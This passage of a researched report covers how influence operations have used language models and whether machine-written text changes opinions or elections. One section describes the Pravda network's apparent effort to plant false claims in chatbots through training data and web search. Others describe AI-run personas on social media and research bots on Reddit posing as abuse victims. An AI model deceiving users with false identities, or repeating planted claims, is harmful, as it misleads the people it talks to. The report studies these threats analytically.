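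Agents will probably make timing and account age less useful for detection, and shared infrastructure and long-term patterns of cooperation more important. This is a judgement based on how the methods work, and outsiders can't easily test it because the large platforms do not publish the details of their defences. In 2019, OpenAI did not think metadata was a complete solution, and called malicious activity online "an unsolved and perhaps intractable problem". But it was somewhat reassured that better text alone would not get a network of fake accounts past a competent platform, and neither the improvement in writing since then nor the use of agents has clearly changed that.

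## How influence operators have used language models

For about four years after OpenAI announced GPT-2, hardly anyone caught a propagandist using a language model. Since 2023, investigators have exposed dozens of cases. People still ran nearly all of these operations, using a model for some of the writing. Most of the posts reached few real readers. The operations whose material spread furthest usually got it into existing news outlets.

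### From forum talk to the first bots

In 2019 OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. These people knew little about machine learning. Some discussed spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had written any code. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but did not say for what purpose.

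The Idaho Medicaid experiment provided the best early evidence of what GPT-2 could do outside a laboratory. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, fine-tuned GPT-2 on comments from earlier Medicaid consultations and sent 1,001 machine-written comments to a federal website over four days. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the site received. Weiss described the experiment in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019).

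Officials are supposed to read every comment they receive, so Weiss didn't need any followers. A thousand comments made up a majority because the public submitted only about 800. Easily generated text is most useful to an operator in settings like this, where the audience is guaranteed and few members of the public take part.

Bots were posting ChatGPT's text on social media within months of its release. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University described 1,140 Twitter accounts that seemed to be doing this, apparently to promote suspicious websites. The researchers found the accounts by searching for stock phrases about being an AI language model, which the operator had failed to remove, so a more careful operator would have been much harder to find.

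### The Breakout Scale

Investigators often compare operations using the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and measures how far an operation's content has spread beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, who later investigated influence operations for OpenAI, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the content has spread | Example, as rated by OpenAI |
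|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no pickup by outsiders | China-linked posts about US technology and tariffs, 2026 |
| 2 | Several platforms with no pickup, or one platform with some | An Iranian network of fake news sites, 2024 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute, 2026 |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Articles by the invented "Dr Manuel Godsin", 2026 |
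| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | A forged email to schools in Peru, 2026 |
| 6 | A policy response, violence or other concrete action | None |

A higher rating does not necessarily mean a larger audience. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI put an operation in Argentina at the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites had published some of its articles, though its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers. OpenAI put a Russian operation at the top of Category 3 because no mainstream outlet had picked up its content. The Russian operation very probably reached more people, since it supplied text to Rybar, a network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The scale also does not measure whether anyone believed what they read.

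### Comments without readers

In May 2024, OpenAI exposed influence operations for the first time. Of the five it identified, two came from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel, and none was rated above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Investigators already knew two of them well. Doppelganger, from Russia, imitates real news sites to weaken support for Ukraine. Spamouflage, from China, promotes the Chinese government and attacks its critics. Michigan Public (2024) reported that both had used OpenAI's models to write comments in several languages, and that Doppelganger had also translated Russian articles into English and French with them.

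Another Russian network, which OpenAI called Bad Grammar, posted political comments on Telegram. The Decoder reported that some of the operators used the models to reply to their own posts. They presumably did this because few other people were replying.

The Iranian operation, the International Union of Virtual Media, used the models for long articles, headlines and website tags. But the FBI had seized its web domains, and social media companies kept removing its accounts. When OpenAI checked in May 2024, the operation's accounts on TikTok and two Russian social networks had 10, 76 and 274 followers. Nimmo thought operators could now produce text easily but still struggled to get it in front of people.

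Better models did not obviously bring influence operations more engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation*, from August 2024, describes a group that wrote articles for five websites posing as progressive and conservative news outlets, and posted comments in English and Spanish. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 2. When the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2035, reappeared the next year, its typical tweets got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, according to OpenAI (2025).

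Two China-linked campaigns did no better in 2026. In one, operators posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. In the other, operators attacked American tariffs and asked ChatGPT for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) rates the campaigns Category 1. Most of the posts drew little or no visible response.

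The people behind the data-centre campaign probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They knew their accounts were a weakness. In one internal report they discussed building trustworthy "daily life" personas on Facebook, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins. So they used a language model to work on distribution as well as writing, although without much success.

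OpenAI had an interest in this case. It needs new data centres, so it could benefit if the public associated opposition to them with China, and accounts connected to the tariff campaign had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data was compromised. But OpenAI also reported that the campaigns exploited concerns Americans already had and did not appear to change public opinion, which makes its account more credible.

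The clearest evidence for Nimmo's point comes from seven tweets that an operator linked to Rybar generated with a single ChatGPT prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

The tweets had different wording, and six are too few for a proper experiment, but wording alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. A language model can write the tweet, but the operator has to build, buy or borrow the account with 600,000 followers. Operators who already have an audience therefore gain more from a language model than those without one.

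### Getting into real outlets

Some operators found readers by getting their articles into existing publications. One Argentine operation began after police arrested Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader. ChatGPT users in several countries wrote articles and comments defending him. One user, in Pakistan, had ties to a business that runs such campaigns for hire and had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account. Rolling Stone's Argentine edition had reported on Rudnev, and some of the accounts complained about the magazine in comments under its music posts. Hardly anyone responded on social media, but regional news sites ran some of the articles.

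Lowe predicted in 2019 that automation would let groups run large campaigns without hiring thousands of writers. The Rudnev campaign partly fits this prediction. Its operators could promote a fairly obscure cause across several countries, but the campaign did not become large.

A Russian operation in Africa invented an expert, "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under the name but no trace of Godsin in the university library's catalogue. The author photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The operator sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of machine writing. A Ghanaian news site published one article that was garbled because somebody had deleted the dashes without replacing them.

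The largest known case of this kind is the Iranian campaign with seven invented reporters, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. The campaign placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write emails offering them to editors. This is a narrower claim than Ahmed's, who called the articles fabricated news stories.

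The number also covers very different kinds of publication. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. On the American site Daily Kos, however, the persona posted in a community section where anyone can publish without review, which is less of an achievement for a propagandist than getting past an editor.

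The same operators also posted batches of social media comments, which attracted little engagement. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators used OpenAI's models for both, so the difference in ratings probably comes from where the text appeared.

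Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought they would have struggled to do this a few years earlier. His is probably the strongest argument that language models let operators do something new. It concerns the quality of the writing, whereas people in 2019 had worried more about the quantity.

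### Front organisations

The operation with OpenAI's highest rating so far relied little on machine-written text. It was a Russian campaign in Latin America that OpenAI named "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in the region. The centre's local employees apparently did not know that they worked for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that much of what the centre published was their original research.

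The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. One report claimed that in May 2026 they had sent an email that appeared to come from an education authority in Lima, telling schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. After the story reached the Polish press, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring professed supporters of Bandera from entering Poland. The operation was the first that OpenAI rated Category 5.

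The operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check their reports against press coverage. They faked some material, including an audio clip in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to say that the government would cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial. But AI-generated material was a small part of their work, and emails can be forged without a language model.

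A second Russian front, the International Burke Institute, claimed to be based in Israel and listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. It published a "sovereignty index" that was favorable to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles linked to the supposed experts came from elsewhere on the internet. The site attributed one article, on migration policy, to an Australian professor of food science.

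Goldstein and colleagues had expected language models to free operators from the need to copy, which had exposed earlier campaigns. These operators copied even though they had ChatGPT, apparently because they wanted real scholarship to make the institute look respectable. They used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising the site. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3. Its official accounts had few subscribers, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each.

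Using ChatGPT also exposed the operators. OpenAI first investigated the promotional posts, which led it to the rest of the institute. The Russians had used ChatGPT to save time on office work, and OpenAI learned about the Social Research Center largely from their status reports.

### Large staffs and harassment

The Chinese operations that OpenAI described in February 2026 still employed hundreds of people, more than they should have needed if language models had replaced propaganda writers in the way people imagined in 2019. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". One report claimed 300 operators in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The operators used AI for monitoring, profiling and translation as well as for writing.

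Few of their posts drew much engagement. In one report, the user's unit claimed to have made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. It said that fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. When the operators attacked the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that October, the videos OpenAI found on one of their YouTube channels had at most four views. The user said that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

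The operators may have had more success with harassment, which does not need a large audience. They spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. They claimed to have posted abusive replies to another critic, Hui Bo, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about what he wrote. They also said they had created dozens of accounts that looked like his. By November 2025 X had restricted Hui's real account, and a search for his name brought up several impostors first. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction.

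The user's reports also mentioned dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. If the reports are true, the operators silenced people without persuading anyone, as OpenAI had feared in 2019. But the evidence that language models caused this is weak. The harassment depended on staff, false complaints and sometimes police officers, who put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives. The online posts that OpenAI traced did not appear to come from its models, and the fake obituary dates from August 2023.

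### Automated personas

A few operators have used models for more than writing. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used its Claude model to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. The service used Claude to write comments and choose whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their content went viral, but the operator seems to have cared more about keeping the accounts going.

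This differs from the bots of 2016, which mostly repeated what people had written, but people still designed the personas and chose the political aims. It was closer to a firm that manages social media accounts than to an AI swarm. The Breakout Scale is poorly suited to it, because an account that slowly wins the trust of a few hundred people would get a low rating even if it influenced them.

In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, about a system for monitoring public debate and producing tailored propaganda. The company had collected profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents linked its work to Hong Kong and Taiwan but did not show that it had run a campaign in the United States. GoLaxy disputed the allegations. A company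 may also exaggerate in documents meant to win contracts.

In August 2026, X claimed to have found a bot farm of 200,000 accounts. If the number is correct, the farm was far larger than any network in OpenAI's reports. X can count its accounts much better than an AI developer can, but the total does not show how many people saw the posts. It also does not show how much of the text came from a language model, since operators ran large bot farms long before GPT-2.

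### A propaganda site before and after AI

Most exposures describe an influence operation only after it has adopted a language model, so they offer no earlier period for comparison. *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 paper in PNAS Nexus by Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett and colleagues, studies an exception. DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, at first mostly copied articles from other publications. In September 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them.

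After the change, the site more than doubled its output and covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues' experiment with 880 American readers suggests that quality did not visibly fall as output grew. These findings are the best field evidence for the 2019 prediction that language models would increase the supply of propaganda.

This evidence comes from one site, and its owners could have decided to expand and to adopt AI at the same time. Wack and colleagues also didn't measure how many people read what the site published. If total readership stayed the same, doubling the number of articles would have halved the average number of readers for each.

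Musser's cost calculation compares a language model with paid writers, but DCWeekly's alternative was copying, which costs almost nothing. A model may not have saved such a site any money on writing. Its advantage was turning other people's articles into text that looked original and had the slant the owners wanted.

### Sites written for advertisers and chatbots

Many machine-written news sites have no political aim and seem to exist to collect advertising revenue, one of the two motives that Zellers and colleagues gave their imagined adversary in 2019. In May 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 49 sites that published mostly AI-generated articles with little human oversight. Two years later it counted 1,271. Part of the increase could reflect better searching, and the count does not measure how many people visited the sites.

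Other sites may have machines as their main intended readers. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that it published more than 3 million articles a year. Since few people visited the sites, the group suggested that their purpose might be to get Russian claims into chatbots, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". (LLM stands for large language model.)

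This could work in two ways. A developer might include the pages in a model's training data, where millions of repetitions could make the model more likely to repeat a false claim. Or a chatbot that searches the web before answering might find the pages and rely on them. The second way is much easier, because it works as soon as a search engine lists the page. It works best on subjects with hardly any reliable pages, which researchers call data voids. For example, if a Pravda site invents a story about a secret laboratory in a small town, nobody else may have written about that laboratory.

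Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and found that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review that, across the four chatbots they tested, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site. They concluded that data voids explained the results better than successful manipulation of the models.

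The two tests measured different things. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network was promoting, and worded some questions as if the claims were true. Its result is a reasonable estimate of how chatbots respond when someone asks about a Pravda story, but a poor one of what ordinary users see. Alyukov and colleagues' lower figures suggest that the problem is limited to narrow subjects. Neither test shows that the network changed what a model learned in training, which would require comparing models trained with and without the network's pages. Both tests are more than a year old, and the chatbots and their search tools have changed since.

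If the tactic works, the network does not need to find human readers, because people already use the chatbot. This would get around the obstacle Nimmo described. The tactic would also depend more on the quantity of text than most of the operations OpenAI exposed did.

### Open-weight models and operations nobody caught

Bot Mutiny reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. All of them involved people who used OpenAI's products and were noticeable enough to be caught. An operator who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no prompts for a company to read.

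This is already happening, if the Chinese status reports are accurate. The user claimed that teams in one province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese open-weight language models. When the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, it refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report to polish. The campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, though the refusal may have caused some inconvenience.

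Operators have also moved between AI companies' tools, so each company saw only part of what they did. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the company banned this Russian operation in 2024 and found the next year that it had returned and was making videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year to an actor OpenAI had banned in 2024.

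The missing cases could bias the record in either direction. A widely read campaign attracts journalists and fact-checkers, so investigators may be more likely to find the successful ones. But they might never notice a patient operator with a few dozen believable accounts, no stock phrases and a private model. The low ratings are therefore good evidence that having ChatGPT does not by itself win an audience, but much weaker evidence about what the most careful groups have achieved.

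## Whether machine text changes opinions and elections

The last step of the 2019 argument was that machine-written text would change what people believe or drive them out of public debate. Large experiments have since shown that people often change their minds after reading a language model's arguments or discussing a subject with it. The effect depends on people paying attention, and most of the change fades within months. Nobody has shown that machine-written posts altered the result of an election, though the available methods would miss a small effect.

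### Reading machine-written propaganda

The experiment closest to the fears of 2019 appeared in PNAS Nexus in 2024. Josh Goldstein, who also led the 2023 forecast on influence operations, and his colleagues took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. One claimed that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. For each subject, the researchers gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate.

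They then surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among people who had read no article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions or threw out articles that missed the point, GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the originals.

GPT-3's propaganda worked about as well as real propaganda, but not clearly better. A propagandist who switched to it would spend less on writers, as Musser calculated, but would not persuade a larger share of readers. Like CSET's 2021 survey, this one showed people the text directly. It also asked for their opinion immediately afterwards, and few Americans probably had firm views on Saudi funding for a border wall.

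### Conversations with a chatbot

GPT-2 could not hold a sensible conversation, so people in 2019 mostly worried about articles, comments and posts. Since ChatGPT, researchers have paid more attention to models that argue with one person at a time.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated the statement again. The study compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

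Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it. Conversations moved opinions by about 10 points and messages by about 7. The effect of conversation was 41% larger than that of the message for GPT-4o and 52% larger for GPT-4.5, both OpenAI models. Seven points is still a lot for a short text, and it suggests that one-way messages can persuade people who read them to the end. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

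The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts, or apparent facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values. Telling the model to provide information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

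Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. Models given a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, sex and politics, gained less than half a point on average. This counts against one of the older fears, that AI would sway voters by tailoring propaganda to each of them.

Making the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The researchers used a language model to check 466,769 claims, and tested its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but instructing the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to provide information lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

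The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. One model was no more persuasive when instructed to make up information than when instructed to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues thought the errors might be a by-product of producing so many claims. If so, a campaign that asked a model for the most convincing arguments could spread a lot of misinformation without intending to.

They also showed that persuasion does not require a large model. They trained a second program to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had a small open-weight model send that one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Withholding a company's best model, as OpenAI did in 2019, would therefore not keep persuasive chatbots away from propagandists.

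Other experiments have generally found that language models persuade people, but their results differ on how much conversation adds. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages and interactive conversations did little better than a single generic message. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. According to PsyPost, these conversations moved support by almost four points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the change remained weeks later.

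### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They also held an online tournament with 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the top tenth. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time, and the most persuasive people could win up to £1,000.

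Participants did not learn whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

| Persuader | Average change in opinion, in points | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

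The AI's main advantage was speed. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did as well as the coached debaters.

People in 2019 had expected quantity to matter across a whole population, but here it mattered within a single conversation. Whether a claim was true also had almost no bearing on whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

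AI could also get people to act. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. However, the 2026 paper cites *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, which found that changes in opinion and behaviour can be unrelated.

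The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared. An operator who wanted to influence an election this way would have to talk to people shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them.

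### Undisclosed bots on Reddit

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested language models on Reddit users who did not know they were in a study. They used r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who changes their mind awards the successful commenter a symbol called a delta.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the bots posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. The researchers put the bots' success rate at three to six times that of human commenters. The bots that did best, by a narrow margin, used a second language model's guesses about a user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics, based on the user's earlier posts.

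The bots also posted under false identities. One claimed to be a rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the comments after Reddit allowed the community's moderators to release them. According to dataqbs' summary, more than two-thirds of the comments used tactics such as adopting an identity or signalling authority.

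The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it was over, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. They objected that nobody had consented, that the community's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and that people had come there to talk to other people. The invented identities made this worse, since users may have confided in an account they believed belonged to a fellow victim. The researchers had also falsely told the language model that the users had given informed consent.

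The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harmful content, and that telling users in advance would have ruined the experiment. Disclosure is a real problem for research on covert persuasion, because people who know they are talking to a bot may react differently, but this does not explain why the bots had to pose as victims of abuse. The draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), justified the work by citing the danger that malicious people would use the same technology to manipulate public opinion. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

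The experiment is stronger evidence than a survey in one respect, because the bots had to compete with other commenters on a real platform. It also shows that a few bots could pass as people in a busy forum for months. But r/ChangeMyView attracts people who want to hear the other side, and its rules reward them for changing their minds. Users can also award a delta for a good point without abandoning their opinion. The same comments would probably persuade far fewer people under an ordinary political post.

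### Talking to a bot and scrolling past one

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divided persuasion into two steps, which they took from the political scientist John Zaller. A person must first receive a message and then accept it. The effect on a population is roughly

share of people who receive the message × average effect on those people

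Nearly everyone in a laboratory experiment reads the text or talks to the AI, because they are paid to. Outside the laboratory, the share who do so can be tiny. Only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in Science. If the conversation moved each of the 73 by 10 points, the average change across all 8,000 would be less than a tenth of a point.

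People may also resent political outreach that tries to persuade them or uses AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaigner or a chatbot had contacted them about a political issue. They reported one penalty for trying to persuade people and another for using AI. They also noted that most experiments on AI persuasion force participants to encounter the message.

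The cost of reaching people also reduces the savings. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, one of the three researchers who argued in 2023 that fears of AI misinformation were overblown, reported cost estimates by Chen and colleagues. Including the price of reaching voters, they estimated that a chatbot cost $48 to $75 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. That saving of a quarter to a half is useful, but modest for a technology that makes the text itself almost free.

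*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on this difference. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks and randomly divided them into three groups. In the first group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. In the second, the chatbot behaved normally. The third group used the normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

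Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a political argument.

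The experiment does not show that the covert effect was zero or exactly one point. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce it. A chatbot that steered every conversation towards politics might have a larger effect, or might just annoy people. A one-point change among hundreds of millions of users would be very large in total, but only the company that runs a popular chatbot, or someone who had tampered with it, could cause it, whereas people in 2019 were worried about outsiders flooding websites with text.

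Most of what people feared in 2019 resembled posts in a feed more than conversations. The false news stories, fake comments and spam on OpenAI's list all have to catch the attention of someone who is doing something else, so the 21-point result is weak evidence about their effects. Goldstein's experiment with propaganda articles is more relevant, but it also didn't test whether the articles could get people to read them. Impersonation is the exception, because a fraudster who writes to one person often gets into a conversation with them.

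The experiments are directly relevant to the later fear of AI swarms that join real communities. If a swarm could start large numbers of conversations that people were willing to have, the laboratory results would be a reasonable guide to its effect. But unlike members of a gardening group, volunteers in a survey know that they will soon discuss politics.

### The elections of 2024

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, the first big election year since ChatGPT's release. Most of the AI-made material that researchers collected was images, video and sound rather than text. The best-known American case was an automated phone call in January that used an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice to tell Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary.

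In a study for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world, which the magazine Wired had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, had used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that people could have made items similar to the deceptive ones without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They concluded that political misinformation was mainly a problem of demand, much as Simon and colleagues had argued.

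This is good evidence about single fake pictures and recordings, but weaker evidence about mass-produced text, because a few hundred dollars per item is cheap for one video but prohibitive for 10,000 comments. The collection also depended on journalists noticing each case, so it would probably have missed a quiet bot network.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, monitored elections as they happened. In May 2024 its researchers reported signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. They later counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election and 11 during the European and French elections together. They found no sign that any of these changed a result, partly because candidates performed about as well as the polls predicted. In its final report, after the American election, the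 institute cautioned that too little data existed on how such material affects voters.

The institute was more worried about indirect effects. Some people thought genuine material was AI-generated, and some politicians who appeared in deepfakes received abuse. Comparing election results with polls would not reveal either harm.

Fake accounts caused the greatest alarm in Romania. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly came first. Intelligence documents described payments to influencers and a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. This is the closest that bot posting has come to overturning an election, although nobody has established how many votes it won. The documents described co-ordinated promotion of videos, which is not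 evidence that language models mattered. If the campaign worked, it did so by showing ordinary content to millions of people.

### The US midterms of 2026

AI was much more visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026, mainly in paid advertisements that campaigns ran openly. Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that researchers had identified more than 200 AI-made commercials by 24 October. Many put candidates in invented scenes. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), quoting the New York Times, describes Republican advertisements that showed opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton.

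Campaigns spent a final total of $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and groups affiliated with the Republicans were behind 90% of the advertisements, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Deck puts the total at more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections. That implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000, so the multiple is large mostly because the 2024 figure was so low. The money went on showing the advertisements to voters, which costs the same however a campaign makes them.

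The Republicans lost control of both chambers of Congress, and James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared in the most deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas. NPR headlined its report *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

Karthik Tadepalli made a more careful version of the argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). If AI advertising had changed many minds late in the campaign, the Republicans, who used it most, should have done better than their polls. Instead, polls in the key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. A large effect in the Republicans' favour is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible, because whatever caused the polling error could easily have hidden an extra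 point or two for them. The comparison also provides almost no evidence about text, since the advertisements were mostly video.

Some campaigns did use language models to write to voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who disliked AI but used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Language models had beaten champion debaters in this format, so the laboratory results were most likely to hold here.

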